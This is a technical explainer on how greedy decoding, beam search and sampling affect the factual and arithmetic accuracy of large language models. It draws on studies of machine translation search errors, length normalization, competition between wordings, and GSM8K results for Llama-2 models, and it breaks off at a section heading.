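# Does beam search or greedy decoding change factual accuracy and reasoning performance in large language models?

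## How a language model's probabilities become an answer

Given some text, a large language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. A decoding method then turns these probabilities into an answer. Greedy decoding picks the most probable next piece every time. Beam search keeps several unfinished answers as it goes and returns the one that scores best as a whole. Sampling draws each piece at random according to the probabilities. For chat-tuned models, the choice of method usually changes accuracy on factual, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions by a few percentage points. Answers that are more probable under the model are not reliably more likely to be true.

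Two recent studies support that short answer. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran three chat-tuned models with and without beam search on five tests of factual accuracy. Most scores changed by less than four points, though one score on a trivia test changed much more. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks and found that settings that produce more probable answers do not reliably improve accuracy.

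### From the next token to the whole text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model takes the prompt and everything written so far and gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability. These probabilities add up to 1. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) supposes that after "The capital of France is" the token "Paris" has probability 0.92. The decoding method chooses a token, and the program appends it to the text, so each choice becomes part of the input for all later ones. The model then computes new probabilities, and the process repeats until the method chooses a special token that marks the end.

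The sequence probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If x is the prompt and y an answer of n tokens, then

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". These products get small very fast. A thousand tokens with a probability of 0.9 each come to about 10⁻⁴⁶. Programs therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities:

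log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Taking logarithms doesn't change the ranking of answers, because a larger number has a larger logarithm. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so a score closer to zero is better.

Researchers call the most probable complete text the mode. In principle, a program could find it by scoring every possible answer, but nobody does this because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) pictures the possible answers as a tree that branches into the whole vocabulary at every token. Practical methods search only a tiny part of this tree.

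### Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step and never returns to the alternatives. In principle, the same prompt therefore produces the same text each time.

Beam search follows k branches at once, where k is the beam width. It begins with the k most probable first tokens. At the next step it extends each branch by every token in the vocabulary, adds each new token's log-probability to that branch's running total, and ranks all the extensions together. It keeps the best k, which may all begin with the same first token. It repeats this step until it meets a stopping rule, then returns the best finished text. With a width of 1, beam search is greedy decoding. Xiao and Zhu consider widths of 2 to 5 usually sufficient and note that gains tend to diminish beyond that.

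Greedy decoding and beam search can return different texts from the same probabilities. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.5, B, with probability 0.4, or a third token, with probability 0.1. The best continuation of A has probability 0.4, and the best continuation of B has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and returns a text with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Beam search of width 2 keeps both A and B for one more step and returns the text that starts with B, which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The numbers come from *How to generate text*, a tutorial by Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used software library for language models. In the tutorial, greedy decoding returns "The nice woman" and beam search returns "The dog has".

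The second text may still be false. If A and B began rival answers to a question, beam search would return the answer with the higher probability under the model, and a common mistake can be more probable than the correct answer.

Beam search does not always find a more probable text than greedy decoding, although the tutorial says it does and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write much the same in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods. In a modified version of the example, A's best continuation has probability 0.3, for a total of 0.15, while B has two good continuations, with totals of 0.20 and 0.18. Beam search of width 2 now keeps both of B's texts and discards A's. If the third token has probability 0.9 after A's text but at most 0.1 after either of B's, greedy decoding finishes with a text of probability 0.135 and beam search with one of at most 0.02. A wider beam usually finds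 a more probable text, and a beam of unlimited width finds the mode, but neither is guaranteed at the widths people use.

Sampling is random. In the original example, plain sampling returns the 0.36 text in 36% of runs, the 0.20 text in 20%, and something else in the rest. Most users adjust the probabilities first, commonly with a temperature. To apply a temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Top-p keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, while top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. If A, B and C are the only tokens available, their probabilities change as follows.

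| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 (unchanged) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the two extremes of temperature. As the temperature rises without limit, all tokens become equally likely. As it falls towards zero, the probability concentrates on the most likely token and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which is why people also call greedy decoding "temperature zero".

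Temperature sharpens the probabilities at each step separately, so a low temperature does not necessarily steer the model towards the most probable answer. In the example, a model with a temperature near zero almost always chooses A and produces the text of probability 0.20, and it almost never produces the text of probability 0.36. Zenn and Geiping call such methods local, and they call methods such as beam search global because they aim at the probability of the entire sequence. Repeated sampling runs give different answers, so a program can take a majority vote among them, which it cannot do with greedy decoding.

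According to Hugging Face's library documentation, *Generation*, the library's text generator decodes greedily by default unless the user turns sampling on. When sampling is on, the generator applies a top-k of 50 unless the user or the model's settings file specifies something else, so someone who asks for sampling at temperature 1 may get a truncated version of it.

### Why two beam searches can return different texts

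Greedy decoding leaves the programmer few choices, but beam search requires deciding how to compare texts of different lengths and when to stop searching. Implementations differ on both.

The first decision arises because every additional token adds another negative number to the log-probability. A search on raw sequence probability therefore favors short texts. Length normalization corrects for this by dividing the log-probability by the length of the text raised to some power α:

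score(y) = log P(y | x) / |y|^α

where |y| is the number of tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 0.6 to 1.0 as the range for α. An exponent of zero switches the correction off, and at 1 the score is the average log-probability per token.

A four-token answer with probability 0.5 per token has a higher sequence probability than an eight-token answer with probability 0.6 per token (0.063 against 0.017), so beam search without length normalization returns the shorter one. With length normalization at α = 1, the scores are −0.69 and −0.51, and the longer answer wins. At α = 0.5, the shorter one wins again. Beam search with length normalization therefore no longer looks for the most probable sequence, and it may return a less probable text than one it rejects. This matters for interpreting the evidence because Zenn and Geiping ran their beam search with vLLM, an open-source program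 for running language models that uses α = 1 by default.

"Length" can mean the length of the answer alone or of the prompt and answer together. An earlier version of the module, vLLM's *beam search*, counted the tokens of both. After a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the two answers above would have lengths of 1,004 and 1,008. The divisors are then almost equal, so normalization has almost no effect and the short answer wins even with α = 1. GitLink's *Fix beam score calculation issue for decoder-only models* shows that Hugging Face's library also divided by the full length until a correction subtracted the prompt.

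The second decision is when to stop. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*, pointed out that two different algorithms are called beam search. The version assumed in many papers keeps the k highest-scoring texts, finished or unfinished, and ends only when all k are finished. The version in popular libraries, which Kasai and colleagues call "first come, first served", moves each finished text to a separate list and continues with k unfinished ones. Once the list holds k texts, the search returns the best of them and discards the unfinished texts, even if one might have ended up with a better score.

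They compared the two algorithms on summarization and translation with BART models, which are much older and smaller than current chat-tuned models. On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, the first-come version scored 34.4 for overlap with the reference summaries, the other version 33.1, and greedy decoding 34.3. Beam search therefore looked slightly better or clearly worse than greedy decoding, depending on the version. In English-to-Polish translation, the first-come version scored lower than the other, 52.1 against 52.7, and both scored far higher than greedy decoding, at 46.0. None of these scores measures factual accuracy. But beam search and greedy decoding differ by only a few points in chat-tuned models, and two versions of beam search can differ by about a point. A comparison that doesn't specify the version is therefore harder to interpret.

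Hugging Face's library now offers three stopping rules for beam search. The search can end as soon as it has k finished texts, when a rule of thumb indicates that a better one is very unlikely, or only when no better one is possible. The strictest rule is simple to apply without length normalization. An unfinished text's probability can only fall as it grows, so the search can end once the best finished text is more probable than every unfinished one. With length normalization, an unfinished text's score can still improve, so the program has to look further ahead.

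Implementations also change. SemanticDiff's *fix(generation): stop beam search per-instance when heuristic satisfied* records a change to the rule of thumb in that same library. Before that change, when the library processed several prompts together, a search that had met the rule kept running until all the others had too, so some outputs were too long.

### The cost in computation and memory

Greedy decoding and sampling take about the same amount of computation. According to Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, each runs the model once per token, and drawing a random number adds almost nothing. Beam search has to evaluate k continuations at every step.

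The delay is smaller than that suggests. In *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) timed the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B on a single graphics processor as it wrote texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens. Beam search and a close variant took 1.13 to 1.41 times as long as greedy decoding, and the ratio grew with the length of the text. A likely reason is that moving data in and out of memory limits the speed of generation more than arithmetic does, as Xiao and Zhu explain, so an otherwise idle processor can evaluate several continuations in little more time than one. Shi and colleagues ran one prompt at a time. On a busy server, the extra continuations would compete with other users' requests, and the delay would presumably be longer.

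Beam search also needs more memory. To avoid repeating work, a model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with each new token. The k texts in a beam can share the entries for the prompt and any opening they have in common, but each needs its own entries from the point where it diverges. These separate entries take up a lot of memory when answers run to thousands of tokens.

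Beam search has become rare, and the extra computation it needs is only one reason. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* reports that developers of conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned it as of 2026, and attributes this to poor open-ended text and a lack of variety. Shi and colleagues noted in 2024 that commercial services then let users set only temperature and top-p. Direct comparisons with beam search therefore come from models that researchers can run themselves, which tend to be smaller than the best commercial ones.

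### The models and the tests

The effects a decoding method can have depend on how the model was trained. Developers first train a base model, which only predicts text and may well follow a question with more questions. Further training to follow instructions and answer users produces a chat-tuned model, which papers also call instruction-tuned or aligned. A reasoning model has additional training to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps of its work, before answering. The decoding method may then make thousands of choices before the answer begins.

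Chat-tuning tends to narrow the differences between decoding methods. Shi and colleagues tested fourteen methods on the base and chat-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the base model solved between 7.8% and 21.2% depending on the method, while the chat-tuned model solved between 16.0% and 21.6%. They attribute this partly to chat-tuning concentrating probability on fewer tokens. Entropy, a measure of how widely the next-token probabilities spread, fell from 1.21 to 0.39 on the same problems. When one token has nearly all the probability, greedy decoding, beam search and sampling will usually choose it. Results from base models are therefore a poor guide to how much the decoding method matters in a chat-tuned model.

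Much of the evidence comes from four benchmarks. GSM8K consists of primary-school arithmetic word problems, each with a single number as its answer. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. FActScore splits a model-written biography into individual claims and measures the share that are correct. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects.

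## Why the most probable text may or may not be the right one

Beam search usually returns a more probable text than greedy decoding, which improves the answer only if the more probable text is also better. In machine translation, where researchers have studied this longest, wide beams find translations that are more probable but much worse. For questions with a right answer, the result depends largely on whether the model makes many different mistakes or mostly the same one.

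### Search errors and model errors

A decoding method can return a bad text for two reasons. A search error occurs when the method fails to find a text with a higher probability than the one it returns. A model error occurs when the model assigns a higher probability to a worse text than to a better one. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) uses the terms this way.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. If it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3, a method that returns "Sydney" has made a search error, which a wider beam may correct. If the probabilities are reversed, the error is in the model, and a perfect search returns "Sydney" every time. A worse search might return "Canberra" by accident. Better search can lower accuracy because search errors sometimes hide flaws in the model, as *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) points out.

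### What happened in machine translation

To count search errors, researchers need to know the most probable translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to identify it without scoring every possible translation. Since additional tokens can only lower a text's probability, their program dropped a partial translation once it was less probable than the most probable finished one so far. They translated 2,169 English news sentences into German and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

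| Method | BLEU | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search for the mode | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, consisting only of the end marker. Suppose the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.001 as the first token, and gives each of the 20 tokens in a good translation a probability of 0.7. The good translation then has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, so the empty one is more probable, although the model would produce it only once in a thousand samples. Beam search of width 10 misses the empty translation if at least ten other first tokens have a probability above 0.001.

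The problem got worse with length, and for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens, the most probable output was empty. With a larger and better model, this was still true of 25.8% of sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

Length explains much of this, but not all of it. When exact search had to match the length of beam search's output, both methods scored 37.0 on the 48.3% of the test set where the computation was feasible, so the remaining search errors made no difference to quality. With length normalization instead, exact search produced translations of about the right length but scored 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 that beam search scored with a small beam and no normalization.

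Quality can fall well before search becomes exact. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) reports BLEU scores for English-to-French translation of 36.4 at beam width 5, 36.3 at width 10, 32.8 at width 100 and 14.7 at width 500.

These results need not mean that the models were bad overall. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that the mode, the single most probable translation, is a poor guide to what a translation model has learned. They drew 1,000 samples for each sentence of a news test set in English and German. On average, the different translations among a sentence's samples together covered only 7% to 9% of the probability. With the probability spread so thinly, the mode is close to arbitrary. When an empty translation appeared among a sentence's 1,000 samples, it appeared about once.

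A random sample can still be a poor choice when the most probable text is bad. In German-to-English translation, single samples scored 26.6 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, while beam search scored 39.4. Small beams worked well in practice even though the most probable text, which beam search is meant to find, was often useless.

### What beam search rewards besides probability

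Meister and colleagues tried to explain this by asking what goal beam search would be pursuing if it were an exact method. Their answer uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. An improbable token has a high surprisal. For greedy decoding, the goal is to maximize

log P(y | x) − λ × Σₜ (uₜ − uₜᵐⁱⁿ)²

where uₜ is the surprisal of the token at step t, uₜᵐⁱⁿ is the lowest surprisal available at that step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at zero, the best text is the mode. As λ grows without limit, any departure from the most probable next token becomes too expensive, and the best text is the one greedy decoding returns. The same construction works for beam search, with sets of k texts in place of single texts.

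Beam search therefore acts like a search for probable text that also penalizes improbable steps. The empty translation has a high sequence probability but begins with a very improbable token, so the penalty rules it out. Meister and colleagues connect this to a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. In their experiments, translations with more uneven surprisal had lower BLEU scores. When they added explicit penalties on uneven surprisal to beam search, BLEU stayed around 36 even at a beam width of 500.

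Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, found that wider beams in three text-generation tasks increasingly selected texts with a very improbable token near the start and probable tokens after it. These texts tended to score worse than texts that were less probable overall but had no such token. Preventing the search from choosing very improbable tokens removed the loss in quality from wide beams.

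This hidden reward is unlikely to make answers more accurate. The cognitive hypothesis concerns different ways to say the same thing, and Meister and colleagues assume that the candidate texts carry roughly the same information. That assumption is reasonable for translations of one sentence, but not for answers like "Canberra" and "Sydney", which are different claims. An answer of one or two tokens also leaves little room to spread surprisal. In a chain of thought, the penalty could help by excluding a bizarre step, or hurt by excluding an unusual step that is needed to solve the problem. The translation experiments can't show which effect is larger.

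### Why tasks with few acceptable outputs escape the problem

A sentence usually has many good translations, while an ungrammatical sentence has only a few sensible corrections. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (*Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, 2022) used this contrast to test whether the number of acceptable outputs explains the failures. They trained models of the same design for translation and grammar correction. To measure how much acceptable outputs vary, they counted the edits needed to turn one human answer into another for the same input, then divided by the average answer length.

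Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then fell sharply, whereas grammar correction quality levelled off at a width of about 10. Beyond that width, beam search found the most probable output for every sentence in the grammar tests. In translation, even a width of 500 missed the most probable output for more than a fifth of sentences in every language pair. The grammar model gave its most probable correction an average probability of about 40%, so that correction was far from arbitrary.

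Within each task, sentences with more varied human answers also had more search errors under greedy decoding, but the correlations were weak, between 0.18 and 0.24. The number of acceptable outputs is therefore a good guide to the difference between tasks but only a rough guide for individual inputs.

### Short factual answers and long chains of thought

Like grammar correction, a short factual question such as "What is the name of Google's email service?" has few acceptable answers. The closest evidence comes from *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023), which computed the exact mode, the single most probable output, for each of 1,000 prompts. It tested LLaMA-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, and Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions tuned to follow instructions or chat. The mode was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA-7B, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco.

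Most of the prompts for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode were factual questions with a single answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, the empty modes came mainly from open-ended requests, such as one for a workout routine. So language models share the failure seen in translation, but it seldom affects short factual questions, and tuning on complete answers makes it rarer. The percentages are a poor guide to current chat-tuned models, which are larger and have had much more training after the base stage.

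A model's most probable answer can be false even when it isn't empty. Guanaco's most probable reply to "Is Daft Punk still together?" was "Yes, they are," although the band had split up in 2021. For such questions, a wider beam is unlikely to produce nonsense, but it can't correct a false answer to which the model assigns high probability.

Chains of thought are harder to classify. An arithmetic problem may have one correct answer but a vast number of acceptable written solutions, so the final answer resembles grammar correction and the chain resembles translation. Whether the most probable text is the right one depends on how strongly the model concentrates its probability. If each token in a 300-token chain has a probability of 0.99, the whole chain has a probability of about 0.05. At 0.95 per token, the chain's probability is about 0.0000002, while the average probability that Alpaca gave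 to an empty answer was 0.000018, about ninety times as much.

On those numbers, the most probable output for a long solution could be empty even if the model is fairly confident. A beam of width 5 would still be unlikely to return it, because the end marker would rarely be among the five most probable first tokens. A more realistic danger is that, without length normalization, a solution that skips steps can outrank a complete one, because each additional line lowers the total probability. Full length normalization can instead favor padding. For example, restating the question adds tokens that are almost certain, which raises the average log-probability without improving the reasoning. In extreme cases the text may repeat itself, which also happens with greedy decoding in long chains.

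None of the translation, grammar or exact-mode experiments tested chains of thought, so these risks are inferences. We have reason to expect wide beams to cause more trouble on long solutions than on short answers, but we can't estimate how much more from these experiments.

### Probability belongs to wordings

A language model gives a probability to each text. It doesn't directly give one to the claim that the text makes. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are three texts that compete for probability even though they give the same answer. To find the probability of an answer m, one has to add up all its wordings:

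P(m | x) = Σ P(y | x), over every text y that means m

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed that ranking multiple-choice options by probability can select the wrong answer, because different wordings of the same idea compete for probability. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which means nearly the same thing but isn't on the list. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can rank higher. GPT-3, a base model from 2020, correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when the other option read "U.S. of A."

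The proposed remedy was to divide an option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is". This favors options that the question makes more likely over options that are common anyway. With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, rose from 33.2% to 58.0%. On an easier science test, ARC-Easy, it fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. The correction also penalizes wordings that are common because they are good answers.

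*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between wordings can reverse the choice only when the texts outside the list of options have more total probability than the gap between the two leading options. If those options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, and all texts outside the list share the remaining 0.15, the second option can't overtake the first even if all of those texts are other wordings of it.

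Probability is also split at individual tokens. Wang, Liu and Liu (2020) note in *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation* that if n next words are equally plausible, each can get a probability of at most 1/n. Beam search therefore favors texts with few plausible continuations at each step, which are often generic. They used a dialogue model to rank the actual human reply among 50 stock sentences chosen without looking at the conversation, such as "What do you do for a living?" The human reply ranked 44.7th on average, much worse than it would in a random order. The fault was in the model's scores, so a more thorough search would not have helped.

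Eikema and Aziz point out that returning the most probable text is the best strategy if only an exact match with one reference text counts as correct. This assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. Most factual and arithmetic tests accept any wording of the right answer, so the better strategy there is to return the answer whose wordings have the highest total probability.

### Shared errors and scattered errors

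Suppose someone asks a model how long swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach. The myth has one wording, "Seven years", with a probability of 0.30. The truth, that gum passes through about as fast as food does, has ten wordings with a probability of 0.05 each. Other texts make up the remaining 0.20. A search for the most probable text returns the myth every time. Sampling gives the true answer half the time, because the probabilities of its ten wordings add up to 0.50.

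Now suppose the question asks for the year of an event. The correct year has one wording with a probability of 0.30, and ten wrong years have a probability of 0.05 each. Search returns the correct year every time. Sampling returns it in 30% of runs and gives one of the ten wrong years half the time.

The probabilities in the two examples are identical, so a method that compares only the probabilities of texts can't distinguish the myth from the correct year. A method that groups texts by meaning can, because it compares the total probability of each answer. For the chewing gum, the truth has a total of 0.50 against 0.30 for the myth. For the year, the truth has 0.30 and no wrong year has more than 0.05. A majority vote over many samples approximates these totals and would be right both times.

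Voting can return a wrong answer when search returns the right one. If the correct answer had one wording with probability 0.30 and a single wrong answer had ten wordings with probability 0.05 each, voting would return the wrong answer, because its total probability is 0.50. Search would return the correct answer, but only because the wrong answer has no standard wording and its probability is split ten ways.

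These examples simplify an argument that Yoshida and colleagues make about noise in training data. Suppose N good texts share a probability of 1 − ε equally, and M bad texts share the remaining ε. A bad text is then the mode if

ε / M > (1 − ε) / N, which is the same as ε > 1 / (1 + N/M)

If a short sentence has 20 equally likely good translations and 10 equally likely bad ones, a bad translation is the most probable text only when the bad ones together have more than a third of the total probability. For a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts and 10 bad ones, a combined probability of 10⁻²⁹ for the bad ones is enough. A model that learned such noisy data perfectly would then give a bad abstract the highest probability, even though sampling would almost never produce it.

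Scattered noise has the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. Sampled stories contain ten mistakes on average, and only about 3 in 100,000 contain none. But each word is more likely to have the right spelling than a wrong one, so the most probable story has no mistakes.

*Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) provides experimental evidence for the shared kind of error. Müller and Sennrich replaced some translations in their training data with copies of the source sentence. A sentence has many translations but only one exact copy. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, beam search copied the source in about half of its outputs. A consensus method, which draws many samples and returns the one most similar to the others,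 kept copies below 10%. The noise was artificial, and the consensus method did not generally beat beam search on clean data.

Some of the exact modes that Yoshida and colleagues list look like shared factual errors. When Guanaco was asked for the words of House Lannister, a family in *Game of Thrones*, its mode was the popular saying "A Lannister always pays his debts", but the official motto is "Hear Me Roar". When Alpaca and Guanaco were asked about the first British instrumental to top the US charts, both modes named "Apache" by The Shadows, in slightly different words, while the reference answer was "Telstar" by The Tornados. Both models descend from LLaMA-7B, so they may well have inherited the error. These single examples illustrate the mechanism but do not show how common it is.

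Greedy decoding can give a different answer from a search for the most probable text, because it picks the first token without comparing whole texts. A first token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that begin with it. If the first question becomes "Does swallowed gum stay in your stomach for seven years?", the myth is "Yes, it does", at 0.30, and the ten true wordings all begin with "No". Greedy decoding picks "No", at 0.50, over "Yes", at 0.30, and goes on to give a true answer. Beam search of width 2 keeps both at first, but returns the myth after the true answers split into ten continuations at 0.05 each.

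Beam search can also have the advantage. Suppose the correct year is 1902, the ten wrong years are all in the 1890s, and the model writes a year as two tokens. Greedy decoding chooses "18", with a total probability of 0.50, over "19", with 0.30, and returns a wrong year. Beam search of width 2 returns 1902. The effect of switching from greedy decoding to beam search therefore depends partly on which answers start with the same tokens.

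### The most probable chain and the most probable answer

In arithmetic, different chains of thought can reach the same answer, just as different wordings can express the same answer. Suppose a farmer collects 16 eggs, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, earning $18. One correct chain subtracts the three eggs first, another subtracts the four first, and a third adds three and four before subtracting. Suppose their probabilities are 0.15, 0.14 and 0.13, while a chain that forgets the baking and reaches $26 has a probability of 0.20. The remaining probability is spread over many other chains with various answers.

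The most probable chain gives 26, but the most probable answer is 18, with a total probability of at least 0.42 across its chains. A search for the most probable chain is therefore wrong every time, while a single sample is right at least 42% of the time and a majority vote over enough samples is almost always right. Actual chains have much smaller probabilities, but only their relative sizes matter here. Beam search doesn't add the probabilities of chains that reach the same answer, so it ranks the three correct chains separately.

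Many other arithmetic mistakes are occasional slips, such as a wrong digit in a solution that uses the right method. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gives the correct result of each step a probability of 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 spread over different slips. If any slip spoils the answer, a sampled solution is right 0.9⁵ of the time, or 59%. Greedy decoding is right every time because the correct result is the most probable at every step, so beam search cannot improve on it.

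### Predictions for the later evidence

If this account is right, search should help when errors are scattered and hurt when they are shared. On arithmetic problems that a model mostly understands, greedy decoding and beam search should both beat a single random sample, with little difference between them because greedy decoding already avoids most isolated slips. Beam search should gain more over greedy decoding on problems where a good solution begins with a less obvious step, if the beam is wide enough to keep that step.

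Majority voting should beat both beam search and greedy decoding on problems with many routes to the right answer. It should fail when most sampled answers rest on the same misreading of the problem, because the wrong answer then gets the most votes. A search that ranks steps with a separate scorer should have a similar weakness if the scorer makes consistent mistakes.

The form of the answer should matter too. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with only a single letter, beam search and greedy decoding can hardly differ. If it reasons before answering, the choice of method can matter.

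A common misconception that people often repeat in the same words is a shared error, and TruthfulQA consists largely of questions that invite such errors. Beam search should help least on these questions, with little or no improvement in accuracy, and it should reduce accuracy when only the myth has a stock wording. An answer's probability should also be a weaker sign of its truth on these questions than on ordinary arithmetic.

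## Direct comparisons on arithmetic and reasoning problems

Researchers compare decoding methods on the same model, prompt and questions. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school math word problems, they have mostly found that chat-tuned models give slightly more correct answers with beam search than with greedy decoding. The gain averages about three percentage points in models that solve fewer than half of the problems, and less than one point in models that solve more. Sampling at temperature 1 does worse than greedy decoding, in one case by more than eleven points.

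### Fourteen methods on Llama-2

In the widest comparison, published in 2024, Shi and colleagues applied fourteen decoding methods to Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, in base and chat-tuned versions. Six are forms of sampling. The other eight involve no randomness and include greedy decoding, beam search and several methods that adjust the model's probabilities, for example to discourage repetition. The base models saw eight worked examples before each GSM8K question, while the chat-tuned models got only an instruction to reason step by step. These models are old and weak by current standards, but few later studies cover such a range of sizes.

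| Llama-2 model | Greedy decoding (%) | Beam search (%) | Difference (points) | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 13.87 | 17.21 | +3.34 | 2.4 |
| 13B base | 28.81 | 29.64 | +0.83 | 0.5 |
| 70B base | 57.39 | 59.44 | +2.05 | 1.1 |
| 7B chat | 24.79 | 28.81 | +4.02 | 2.3 |
| 13B chat | 34.57 | 39.73 | +5.16 | 2.7 |
| 70B chat | 51.93 | 50.87 | −1.06 | −0.5 |

Beam search came out ahead in five of the six models and slightly behind in the largest chat-tuned one.

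### How much of the difference could be chance

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and a different set of 1,319 would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance variation. If two methods have accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n questions each, the standard error of the difference is

√[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ]

For the 7B chat model, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.248 × 0.752 + 0.288 × 0.712) / 1,319], or about 1.7 points, so the gain of 4.02 points is about 2.3 standard errors. By convention, researchers take a difference seriously once it reaches about two standard errors. The gains for the 7B and 13B chat models pass that threshold, and the loss for the 70B chat model is well within what chance could produce.

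This formula treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, but both methods answered the same ones. Many questions are so easy or so hard that the model gets the same result either way, and these tell us nothing about which method is better. A paired test ignores them. If b questions are right only with beam search and c are right only with greedy decoding, the difference in standard errors is roughly

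(b − c) / √(b + c)

With the 7B chat model, beam search solved 380 questions and greedy decoding solved 327, a gain of 53. If the methods had different results on 200 questions, that gain would be 3.7 standard errors. The unpaired formula gives 2.3 because it treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, which would produce different results on about 519 questions. With the 70B chat model, beam search solved 14 fewer questions than greedy decoding, a loss of only one standard error if the methods had different results on 200 questions. Readers can't run the paired test on the published results because accuracy scores alone don't show how many questions had different results. The test would probably strengthen the evidence for the two gains and leave the loss unconvincing.

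The tuning in this experiment favors beam search over greedy decoding. Shi and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on each dataset. Beam search had two settings to choose from, widths of 4 and 8, and temperature sampling had nine, while greedy decoding has nothing to tune. If they chose by the same scores that they reported, and both widths were equally good, luck alone could have raised beam search's score by up to about 0.7 points.

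The largest gain, in the 13B chat model, looks especially unreliable. Twelve of the other thirteen methods also beat greedy decoding on that model, including all six forms of sampling, which suggests that the greedy score was unusually low. Shi and colleagues also tested two copies of the model that were compressed by storing its numbers at lower precision. In those copies, beam search beat greedy decoding by only 1.4 and 1.6 points.

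### What chat-tuning and size change

Shi and colleagues measured how much the choice of decoding method matters by dividing the standard deviation of the fourteen scores by their average. On GSM8K, this relative spread was 23.1% for the 7B base model and 6.3% for its chat-tuned version. For the 70B models, it was 11.9% and 2.3%. They concluded that both greater size and chat-tuning make the decoding method less important.

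As with the programming problems, they link the effect of chat-tuning to lower entropy, which fell from 1.05 to 0.27 on GSM8K in the 7B model. If they used natural logarithms, a typical step in the base model is about as uncertain as a choice among 2.9 equally likely tokens, compared with about 1.3 in the chat model. They add that chat-tuned models repeat themselves less and structure their answers more, which also leaves less for a decoding method to change. They give entropy figures only for the 7B models, so those figures can't explain the trend with size.

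The trend with size is also weaker than it looks in percentages, which divide the spread by an average score that is higher for larger models. In points, the standard deviation of the base models' scores grew from 3.3 at 7B to 5.1 at 13B and 6.7 at 70B. For the chat-tuned models, it fell slightly over the same sizes, from 1.6 to 1.5 to 1.2. Chat-tuning clearly narrowed the spread on this test at all three sizes.

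At 7B, chat-tuning halved the spread between decoding methods in percentage points, but beam search's gain over greedy decoding rose from 3.3 to 4.0 points. The spread narrowed mostly because chat-tuning made sampling less harmful to accuracy. The worst sampling method scored 8.0% with the base model, about half beam search's score, but 23.2% with the chat model.

### Beam search on other chat-tuned models

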